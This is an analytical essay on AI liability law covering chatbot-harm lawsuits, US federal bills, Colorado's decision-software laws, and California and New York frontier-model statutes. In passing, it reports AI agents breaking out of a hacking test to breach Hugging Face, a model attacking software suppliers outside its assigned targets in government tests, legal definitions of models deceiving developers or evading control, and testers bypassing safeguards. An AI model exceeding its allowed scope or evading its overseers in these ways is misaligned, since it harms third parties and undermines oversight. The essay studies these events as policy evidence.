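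A user's misconduct can still reduce what the company pays. In many states, if a jury put the family's loss at $10 million and assigned 30 percent of the blame to the victim, the family would receive $7 million. Jurors would probably assign less blame to a distressed child than to an adult.

OpenAI's argument on causation is stronger. It says Raine told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at 11, years before he used it, and that he had sought help from people who ignored him. The law does not excuse a defendant just because the victim was already vulnerable, but a jury may still conclude that Raine would have died anyway. The chat logs filed to support these claims are under seal, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI describes them fairly. No verdict or settlement appears to have become public by late 2026.

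### Victims who never used the chatbot

In some of the newer suits, the victim was a third party rather than the chatbot's user. The estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself in August 2025, is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions about her. The widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University is also suing the company. She claims that the suspect used ChatGPT to help plan the attack, according to DT Next's *Product liability*, an editorial in favour of such suits.

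To win in negligence, these claimants must show that OpenAI owed a duty to someone it had never dealt with. US law generally imposes no duty to control another person's behaviour without a special relationship, such as that between a therapist and a dangerous patient. The rule is different if the defendant helped create the danger. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the California Supreme Court held a radio station liable after a contest it broadcast led teenagers to race across Los Angeles and force another driver off the road, killing him. Adams's estate can argue that reinforcing a man's delusions resembles running that contest. OpenAI can reply that the station urged its whole audience to hurry, whereas ChatGPT was answering one troubled man.

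Duty is less of an obstacle in product liability, because California has let injured bystanders sue the makers of defective products since 1969. But causation is difficult to prove under either theory. The killer made his own decision, and courts often find that a crime breaks the chain of causation unless the defendant could have foreseen it. A company with years of evidence that users discuss suicide may have had much less warning that one of them would attack his mother.

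Evidence is also harder to get when the victim was not the user. A user's parents may be able to open his account and read the conversations, as Raine's parents did, but the widow of a shooting victim has to get the suspect's conversations from him, the police or OpenAI. OpenAI cannot use its terms of service against her, because she never accepted them, but it can still blame the gunman.

The link between an AI company and the harm is more direct when its system produces the harmful material. In *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings*, the plaintiff alleges that a chatbot altered photographs at users' request to depict her in sexually explicit images. She sued the chatbot's maker but none of those users, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026). Her claims include product liability, negligence, public nuisance and breach of privacy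 statutes. The maker can blame the users for requesting the images, but its own product generated them.

### Three proposals in Congress

Parents of teenagers who had died testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2025. Later that month, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, groups of claimants, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue in federal court, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*. The classification would settle whether an app counts as a product, although the First Amendment would still apply.

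Under the bill, a developer could be liable for a defective design, a failure to warn, a broken express promise about the product, or a product in an unreasonably dangerous condition. A claimant alleging a defective design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative was feasible. The claimant could use circumstantial evidence if that kind of harm ordinarily results from a defect, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. This would help a family that could not prove exactly what went wrong inside the model.

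A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified the system without the developer's permission or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, the deployer could ask to be dismissed from the case, as long as the developer was solvent and subject to the court's jurisdiction. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, anyone who "substantially modifies" a system also counts as a developer. A downstream developer that fine-tuned a model could therefore face the same claims as the company that trained it.

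Bexis (2025), on the Drug and Device Law blog, criticised the bill for not making clear what counts as a defect in software. He also found it one-sided, because breaking a relevant safety rule would make a product defective, while obeying the rule would only be evidence in the company's favour. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is milder, since a breach only creates a presumption of a defect. The bill's one-sidedness is defensible if safety rules set a minimum, as in Shavell's model, because a company that meets the minimum may still have ignored a cheap precaution.

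Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, released the Trump America AI Act as a discussion draft on March 18, 2026. It would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers for physical, financial, reputational and psychological harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). A claimant would not need to prove that a safer design existed if the actual one was "manifestly unreasonable". Deployers that substantially modified or intentionally misused a system would count as developers. If a developer and a deployer both contributed to the harm, the victim could collect the full award from either, and the two companies would have to divide the cost between themselves. This protects victims better than a fixed split when one of the companies is bankrupt, but it could leave a small deployer paying for a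 mistake that was mostly the developer's.

The third proposal is the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, a discussion draft that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on October 7, 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Trahan's press release, which Targeted News Service carried, is about harm caused by developers' agents, and its headline does not mention deployers. A bill on hacking that Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced on October 1 separates the two roles. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage, and developers would be liable if they omitted reasonable safeguards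 despite having reason to know what the agent could do.

Both Senate proposals on product liability place most of the burden on developers, even when the harm comes from an everyday use. The AI LEAD Act does this for all developers, regardless of the size of their models. Blackburn's draft would also fine developers of advanced AI at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part in federal evaluations, so it combines liability for ordinary products with a separate duty for frontier development. *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) also recommends two tracks, one for catastrophic risks from frontier models and another for consumer harm.

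None of these texts appears to have become law by late 2026. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and are preparing bills on company liability and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

### What general law achieved

Garcia's case went from complaint to settlement in about 15 months, quick for a novel claim against one of the world's largest companies. She got past the motion to dismiss without relying on an AI statute. The suits seem to have changed products before any jury reached a verdict. Thubron reported that OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s after the Raines sued, and Character.AI introduced new limits for minors.

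These changes came after children had died, and a remedy for one danger may not prevent the next. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who say ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing their daughter's anti-seizure medication. California's legislators did not consider lawsuits enough, and passed chatbot safety bills after the cases drew their attention. Shavell's factors help explain why. A company may know far more about its chatbot than parents do, and few families can keep a lawsuit going for years, so a duty to protect minors from the start has advantages even when the company could pay for the harm.

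Character.AI may not be able to pay damages. The company, which was valued at $1 billion in 2023, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its assets and liabilities were each between $50 million and $100 million, and it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. It hopes to resolve the remaining private suits and state investigations together in bankruptcy court. The lawsuits added to its high computing and staff expenses. Five awards of $20 million would have used up all its assets, so even a consumer chatbot company can be unable to pay the judgments against it. Whether future claimants against such a company receive anything could depend on a legal theory that also makes a supplier as rich as Google liable.

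These cases are also a poor guide to most business uses of AI. Character.AI, OpenAI and xAI each built a chatbot and offered it to the public themselves, so nobody had to decide whether the developer or a separate deployer was liable. The harm was usually visible too, and the victim or a relative knew that a chatbot was involved. When a hospital or employer uses another company's software and it misjudges a patient or job applicant, that person may never learn that there is anyone to sue.

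## Colorado's rules for high-stakes uses and their replacement

In May 2024, Colorado became the first US state to put broad restrictions on how private companies use AI. In May 2026, before those restrictions took effect, the state replaced them with a narrower law that applies from January 1, 2027. Both laws fall between leaving AI to general law and regulating frontier development. They add AI-specific duties, but only where a company uses AI to make important decisions about people.

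### The 2024 act

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, decisions about a Colorado resident's education, job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. Like the European Union's high-risk category, Colorado's was based on use. Training compute and cost were irrelevant, so a simple scoring program could qualify while a frontier model that nobody used for such decisions did not. The act would not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, because no program decided anything about a consumer.

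Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. A tool that applies the same rule to everyone can still have a discriminatory impact if it rejects one group more often without good reason. The standard resembles negligence, but only the attorney general could enforce the act, so victims could not sue under it. A company that followed the act's procedures was presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could rebut that presumption with evidence.

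Deployers had to carry out most of the procedures. They had to run a risk-management programme and write an impact assessment for each high-risk system at least once a year and within 90 days of any substantial change. The assessment covered the system's purpose, data and performance, any known or foreseeable risk of discrimination, and the steps taken against it. Deployers also had to check each system for discrimination every year and report any they found to the attorney general within 90 days. Developers had to give deployers the documents they needed for this work, and had a similar duty to report.

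### Delays and a frozen law

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 act with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, the National Law Review reported. The start date moved from February to June 30, 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. *Clock is ticking on Colorado's new AI rules* (Luitel, 2026) reports that xAI sued to stop the law in April 2026 and that the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The Trump administration was also trying to override state AI laws in general.

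On April 27 the federal court blocked enforcement with what Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, calls a temporary restraining order. Both sides had asked for the order, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), so it is little evidence of how the case would have ended. The legislature then passed the replacement by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, and Polis signed it on May 14. Since the original act never bound anyone, nobody knows what its assessments would have cost or how much discrimination they would have revealed.

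The enforcement freeze also covers the replacement law. Colorado's Department of Law adopted detailed rules on November 19, and xAI then had 28 days to ask the court to block the law. The attorney general cannot enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that request, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). Luitel describes the order as covering any violation that occurs before then, so the attorney general might never be able to penalize a company that ignored its new duties in January 2027, and nobody else can enforce those duties.

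### What the new law keeps and drops

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* drops the duty of care, the risk-management programmes, the impact assessments and the 90-day reports. According to Luitel, business groups had called the programmes and assessments burdensome and unworkable. The bill mainly leaves people with rights to information, correction and reconsideration. These rights apply when software "materially influences" a decision, meaning its output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome.

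The replacement covers almost the same list of decisions, without legal services, but some of the coverage is limited. The list includes public benefits, yet the state's lawyers say the law does not bind state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). Hospitals are largely exempt except as employers. They must give patients more than a general notice that they use advanced technologies only when software helps decide who gets financial assistance, so a patient whom a diagnostic program misjudged would learn little from the notice.

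Someone refused a job or a loan would have these options:

| | 2024 act (never in force) | 2026 act | Existing discrimination law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | Notice of the system and its purpose | Notice, which can be a prominent public posting | No general duty to mention software |
| After a refusal | Principal reasons, the system's contribution, and the type and source of data | Within 30 days, a plain description of the decision and the software's role, with more on request | Lenders must give reasons or offer them on request; employers usually need not |
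| Second look | Correction of data, and an appeal to a person if technically feasible | Correction of data, and human review if commercially reasonable | None before a complaint |
| Search for patterns across applicants | Yearly, by the deployer | No duty | Left mostly to the claimant |
| Who can go to court | Attorney general | Attorney general | The applicant, in job cases after a complaint to an agency |

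If a screening program ranks a woman too low for an interview because it misread the dates of her last job, under the 2026 act she can have the dates corrected, but she cannot demand a correction of the score itself. She can also ask for a human review. The reviewer must have training and the power to overrule the decision, must look at the available evidence, and may not simply defer to the software.

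The employer can refuse the review if the review would not be commercially reasonable. The adopted rules require the employer to support a refusal with specific evidence, and the relevant factors include the possible harm to the applicant, the cost and the availability of qualified staff, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A bank that turned down a mortgage would probably find a refusal harder to justify than a shop with 5,000 applicants for weekend work would.

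Neither version of the law provides her any compensation. To recover lost wages, she has to use discrimination law, which the 2026 act leaves intact. She would first file a complaint with Colorado's civil rights agency within 300 days, and could later sue. She could try to show that the employer treated her worse because of her sex, or that the program rejected women disproportionately. The employer can answer the second claim by arguing that its method is job-related and necessary for the business. If the program misread men's dates just as often, she probably has no discrimination claim, and would get a second look at the decision but no lost wages.

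Borrowers gain less from Colorado's law than job applicants do, because federal law already entitles borrowers to know why a lender refused them credit. A lender can use its federal notice to satisfy the state law if the notice contains what Colorado requires.

The 2026 act also divides liability for discrimination between developer and deployer according to fault, and a developer is liable only if the deployer used the software as intended. If a court awarded a job applicant $100,000 and found the software vendor 60 percent at fault, the employer would owe $40,000. If the vendor were bankrupt, the applicant could not collect the other $60,000 unless existing law made each company liable for the full amount. Senator Blackburn's draft would avoid this by letting the victim collect the full award from either company. Colorado does void contract terms that would make one company pay for the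 other's discrimination, so a large vendor cannot use its bargaining power to pass the cost of its own mistakes to a small employer.

### The burden on ordinary firms

National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* points out that laws on frontier models bind a small set of developers, while Colorado's law reaches a far wider range of companies. A duty that is cheap for one firm can be expensive in total when it applies to thousands. For example, using invented numbers, if 20,000 firms each spent $3,000 a year, the total would be $60 million, and ten frontier developers would each have to spend $6 million to match it. A frontier developer also has specialist staff and can spread its costs over a vast number of users, advantages that a landlord with one screening tool lacks.

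Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that Colorado had published no estimate of compliance costs. He asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. Luitel, who builds compliance programmes, compared the timetable to announcing a building code for January and delivering the text in December. The complaint about timing is fair, because the state adopted the rules only six weeks before the law's start date.

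The 2024 act excused some deployers with fewer than 50 employees from risk programmes, impact assessments and a public statement about their systems. The new law drops that exemption, but the loss has limited effect because the law doesn't impose those duties on anyone. It does require small deployers to provide notices and appeals, as the 2024 act would have, and adds a duty to keep records for three years. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), California instead limits its rules on automated decisions to businesses that its privacy law covers, so many systems fall outside them.

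The number of firms that must comply depends heavily on the meaning of "materially influence". An October draft of the rules would presume that a program had influenced a decision if a manager saw its score and the decision matched it, even if the manager had also interviewed every candidate. The employer could try to prove otherwise, but National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) warns that this could be burdensome. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that some speakers at the October 26 hearing wanted the test to depend on how much the decision-maker had relied on the software. That test would exclude cases where a manager reached her own view, but it would also let an employer avoid the law by claiming that she had, which an applicant could hardly disprove.

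The number of firms is a weaker argument against regulating uses at all. Those firms make the decisions that hurt people, and their new duties are fairly light. A firm can post one notice for all applicants, vendors must supply much of the information, and a firm that finds the duties too expensive can make its decisions without the software.

### Discrimination that no single applicant can see

Civil-rights and privacy groups have a different objection, that notices without testing leave much of the harm undetected. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply for a job, and a program selects 300 of the men and 200 of the women for interviews. The women's selection rate is two-thirds of the men's, well under the four-fifths that US agencies have traditionally used as a warning sign. All 1,500 rejected applicants receive a notice that software ranked them. At the men's rate,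 100 more women would have had interviews, but none of the 800 rejected women can tell from her notice whether she is one of them. A human reviewer who reads a single file may also find nothing wrong.

A lawyer could get the figures from the employer during a lawsuit, but needs a reason to sue first. Federal agencies are less likely to seek them, because President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to cases based on disproportionate impact. For such reasons, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law has backed a federal bill that would require independent tests of these systems before and after companies deploy them.

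The 2024 act might not have caught the problem either. Deployers could write their own assessments, without an outside auditor or any prescribed statistical test. The attorney general could demand to see the assessments, but the public could not get them through a records request. Still, the act would have required deployers to check for discrimination every year, which would be hard to do honestly without comparing selection rates. Lenders would have had more trouble than employers, because federal rules generally forbid them to ask about an applicant's race except for mortgages, so they would have had to estimate it.

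Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish independent bias audits. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The law leaves employers a lot of room to decide that it doesn't cover them, so the missing audits do not prove that the others broke it. But they suggest that requiring many firms to test their tools achieves little unless somebody checks that they comply.

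Colorado has budgeted very little for checking compliance. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the fiscal year in which the 2026 act takes effect, assuming the department would need four-tenths of an extra employee. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, but until 2030 the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed, unless it was knowing or repeated.

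Requiring vendors to do the testing would ease both the burden on small firms and the shortage of inspectors, because one vendor may supply thousands of employers and can run a test once for all of them. The 2024 act partly did this by requiring developers to explain how they had evaluated their systems for discrimination, and by letting some small deployers pass on the developer's assessment instead of writing their own. However, a vendor's test cannot detect all discrimination, because the same program may treat women fairly at one company and badly at another that sets a higher cut-off score or draws different applicants. Only the employer has the figures that would show this.

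## California's vetoed duty of care and the disclosure law that followed

Colorado's laws apply to software based on the decisions it helps make, but California's legislators have twice passed bills that regulate companies based on how much computing power was used to train a model, regardless of its later use. The first, SB 1047, would have required frontier developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. It passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, which mainly requires the same companies to disclose how they manage the risk of catastrophes.

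### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations (calculations such as one multiplication) and more than $100 million to train. A company that fine-tuned a covered model counted as a developer only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. These thresholds excluded nearly every business that adapts a model for its own use.

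The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. A developer would not have been responsible if its model only repeated information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

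Before training began, the developer would have had to secure the model against theft, write a safety plan and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Before releasing the model, it would have had to test for critical harms and add safeguards, and it could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered how good its safety plan was, whether it followed the plan, and how the plan compared with those of similar developers. None of these factors was conclusive, so a court could have found the whole industry careless. Courts already have this power in negligence cases. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not carrying working radios, even though few tugboats had them.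 SB 1047 would have added a way to enforce the duty before anyone got hurt.

A full shutdown meant halting a model's training and shutting down every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. Operators of large computing clusters also had to be able to cut off a customer who was training or running a model. These powers help only if someone recognises the danger in time. OpenAI could have stopped its tests at any point before its agents reached Hugging Face, but its on-call staff advised that there was no need to.

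The attorney general could have sued over a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used for training, rising to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. The hypothetical developer that refused to spend $200 million on a precaution might still have refused after the first penalty, but a court could also have ordered it to stop the violation. If a company had split itself into subsidiaries to avoid liability, the court could have made the whole group pay.

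The attorney general could also have sought damages, including punitive damages, which exceed the loss in order to punish the defendant. The bill didn't specify whether victims would receive any of that money. It gave them no new right to sue, though it didn't affect their existing claims. It might still have helped them, because California law presumes negligence when a defendant breaks a statute meant to prevent the kind of injury that followed.

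### Newsom's veto

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by cost and size without considering whether anyone used them in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He thought it would burden even the most basic functions of a large system and miss smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous.

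The first half of that objection applies better to hiring and lending than to weapons. A person planning an attack with a pathogen could use an ordinary chatbot, and no regulator would classify that setting as high-risk in advance. The Hugging Face breach later showed that a model can do damage without having any customers. The burden on basic functions was also smaller than Newsom implied, since the bill's duties concerned only critical harms. *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, replied that the bill mostly required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That summary understates the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which could have kept a product off the market.

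Newsom's argument about smaller models was stronger. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek built R1 on a model that used 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Engineers usually count six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of California's threshold. R1 came out months after the first version of o1, so a computing threshold may still cover the first company to reach a new capability, but it works less well for the companies that follow.

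GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill* reported that Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, saw the veto as a defeat for public oversight of very large companies. Newsom agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He asked a group of researchers, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, for advice, and their report became part of the stated basis for SB 53.

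### SB 53 and the published framework

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but drops the cost test. The operations counted now include any later fine-tuning by the developer. Most of the law's duties apply to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

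SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects the weights. The framework must also cover risks from the company's internal use of its models. The law sets no minimum standard for the commitments in the framework, so a company can make weak commitments and still comply by meeting them. It can also weaken them later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under SB 1047, a court could have found a safety plan inadequate even if the company had followed it perfectly.

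A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model, and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. The law bars materially false statements about catastrophic risk in any framework or report, but excuses reasonable mistakes made in good faith.

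The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of these ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
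- evading the control of its developer or user

This leaves out some very large harms. A hundred suicides linked to one chatbot over a year would not be a single incident. A cyberattack that did $2 billion in damage might not count either if criminals closely directed the model carrying it out, because the model would have had human oversight. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure.

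### Incidents, whistleblowers and penalties

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The narrow definition covers theft of model weights or loss of control of a model, if either kills or injures someone; harm from a catastrophic risk; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

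Under these rules, OpenAI might not have had to report the events that led to the Hugging Face breach. Nobody was physically hurt, so only the deception category could apply, and it is debatable whether agents that broke out of a hacking test had deceived anyone. Even if the administrator-level break-in that OpenAI found on July 5 had qualified, the report would not have been due until July 20, a week after the attack ended. SB 1047 would have required reports within 72 hours, and its definition of a reportable incident included a critical failure of technical controls that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. That report could have been due on July 8, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

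Employees may notice problems that a company does not report. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing staff who work on safety incidents for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Late amendments removed contractors from the protection against retaliation, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Staff with no responsibility for safety incidents must rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

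The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can seek it, and only from a large frontier developer, so smaller frontier developers have duties but face no penalty under this part of the law. A single $1 million fine would do little to deter a company that saves $200 million by ignoring a promise in its framework, though a public finding that it had lied about safety could drive away customers and lead to lawsuits.

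Victims cannot claim damages under SB 53. They keep their existing claims under general law, and complying with SB 53 does not protect developers from those claims. California legislators have considered that kind of protection in a separate bill, SB 813, and a register of AI auditors in AB 1405. The documents developers publish may help a victim in court, because a broken promise is useful evidence of carelessness. The confidential reports will be harder to use, since the law exempts them from public records requests.

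### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature first passed a bill closer to SB 1047. The original RAISE Act banned the deployment of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations, according to BillTrack50. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and copies most of SB 53, including its definition of an incident. It also adopts California's $500 million revenue test and reduces the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New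 York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Davis Polk notes that New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, lets a state office write further rules, and has no whistleblower protections. Large developers must register and pay the office's costs. Victims again get no right to sue under the act but keep their existing claims.

### The case for regulating only use

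Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, argues that all such laws have the wrong target. He wrote it for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. He notes that if someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not regulate how hammers are made. Legislators also left the internet's basic protocols unregulated, which he believes helped the internet grow. Fraud and discrimination are already illegal with or without AI, so he would give prosecutors more training and money to enforce existing law. He thinks rules on development mostly help large companies that can afford the lawyers.

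The last point applies less to SB 53 than to the bills Perault had in mind, because few start-ups have revenue above $500 million. The hammer comparison is also selective, since governments do regulate how companies make aircraft, medicines and explosives. They do this because punishing the user afterwards would be too late or achieve too little. Someone who kills thousands of people with a pathogen cannot compensate the victims, and the threat of prison won't deter an attacker who is willing to die.

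Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher and co-founder of the teaching group fast.ai, argues more broadly in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that nobody can guarantee people will use a general-purpose model only for good, just as nobody can for a computer or a pen. Enforcing such a guarantee, he says, would require restricting powerful models to a few companies and governments, which would then hold dangerous power over everyone else. In a 2024 essay prompted by SB 1047, he added that published weights are just a file that does nothing until someone runs it as part of a system. He would therefore regulate deployment but not release.

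Howard's worry about power is a strong argument against licences that only a few companies could get, but a much weaker one against a duty to publish a safety framework, which leaves anyone free to train a model. His distinction between release and deployment also fits a small research group that shares its weights better than a company that runs thousands of agents on its own computers.

These laws can also raise free speech problems. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A developer could argue that publishing weights deserves the same protection, although people can't read billions of numbers the way they read code. Disclosure requirements can conflict with the First Amendment too. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), another federal appeals court found that California had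 probably violated it by making social media companies report how they define and moderate hate speech and disinformation. SB 53 requires less contentious information, so it should be easier to defend.

### Do dangerous capabilities appear unexpectedly?

Anderljung and colleagues would regulate models that could have dangerous capabilities, without waiting for proof that they do, because developers may not discover a capability until after release. They wrote in 2023 that the models then in use did not appear to pose severe risks to public safety. They excluded narrow models, such as those that search for toxic molecules, because they thought more targeted laws would suit them better. They also admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a statute.

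Since then, developers have begun to treat some of their models as dangerous, at first as a precaution. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

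A randomised trial run that summer gives some reason for doubt. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports on 153 people with little laboratory experience who spent eight weeks attempting tasks like those needed to build a virus from its genetic code. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. The models gave no significant help in completing the core sequence of tasks, but only four people in the AI group (about 5 percent) and five in the other group (about 7 percent) completed it. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and the researchers' combined estimate ranged from a moderate disadvantage to more than a doubling of success. The trial is evidence against the idea that chatbots of 2025 enabled novices to make viruses, but it cannot rule out a smaller effect, and it didn't test experts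 or later models. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but judged that it had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

The evidence on hacking is stronger. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that the best models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber risk. OpenAI's 2025 framework reserved that level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Developers have commercial reasons to call their models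 powerful, so outside tests are valuable. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the institute tested an early version of Astra with some safeguards off. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, the model attacked software suppliers outside its assigned targets without being asked to, compared with 6.3 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

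These results support a narrower version of the claim. The tests showed that models were getting better at hacking, but predicting what a particular model would do with that skill was much harder. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that no test before release can cover every tool a system might use and every setting it might work in, so regulators should evaluate AI continuously in real use. Continuous evaluation would catch problems that laboratory tests miss, but it would catch an incident like the Hugging Face breach only if it included the developer's own use.

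### Can developers control a model after release?

The UK institute's testers reported in 2025 that they had found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined, which supports the claim that deployed models are hard to control. But experts needed 10 minutes to find a general method of getting help with biological misuse from one model, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Investment can therefore make safeguards much better, though testers can still get around them. Usually only the developer can make that investment, because a hospital or shop that rents access to a model cannot retrain it. This supports a duty on developers even when someone else's use of the model causes the harm.

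Both sides rely on the fact that models spread quickly. An IEEE Spectrum article of February 2026, as AI-Radar summarises it, argues that licences and limits on published weights don't work because anyone can copy a released model at almost no cost, and less scrupulous companies avoid rules that careful ones obey. It proposes matching duties to the risk of each use instead. Anderljung and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, that the last chance to check a model is before its weights are published, because nobody can recall it afterwards.

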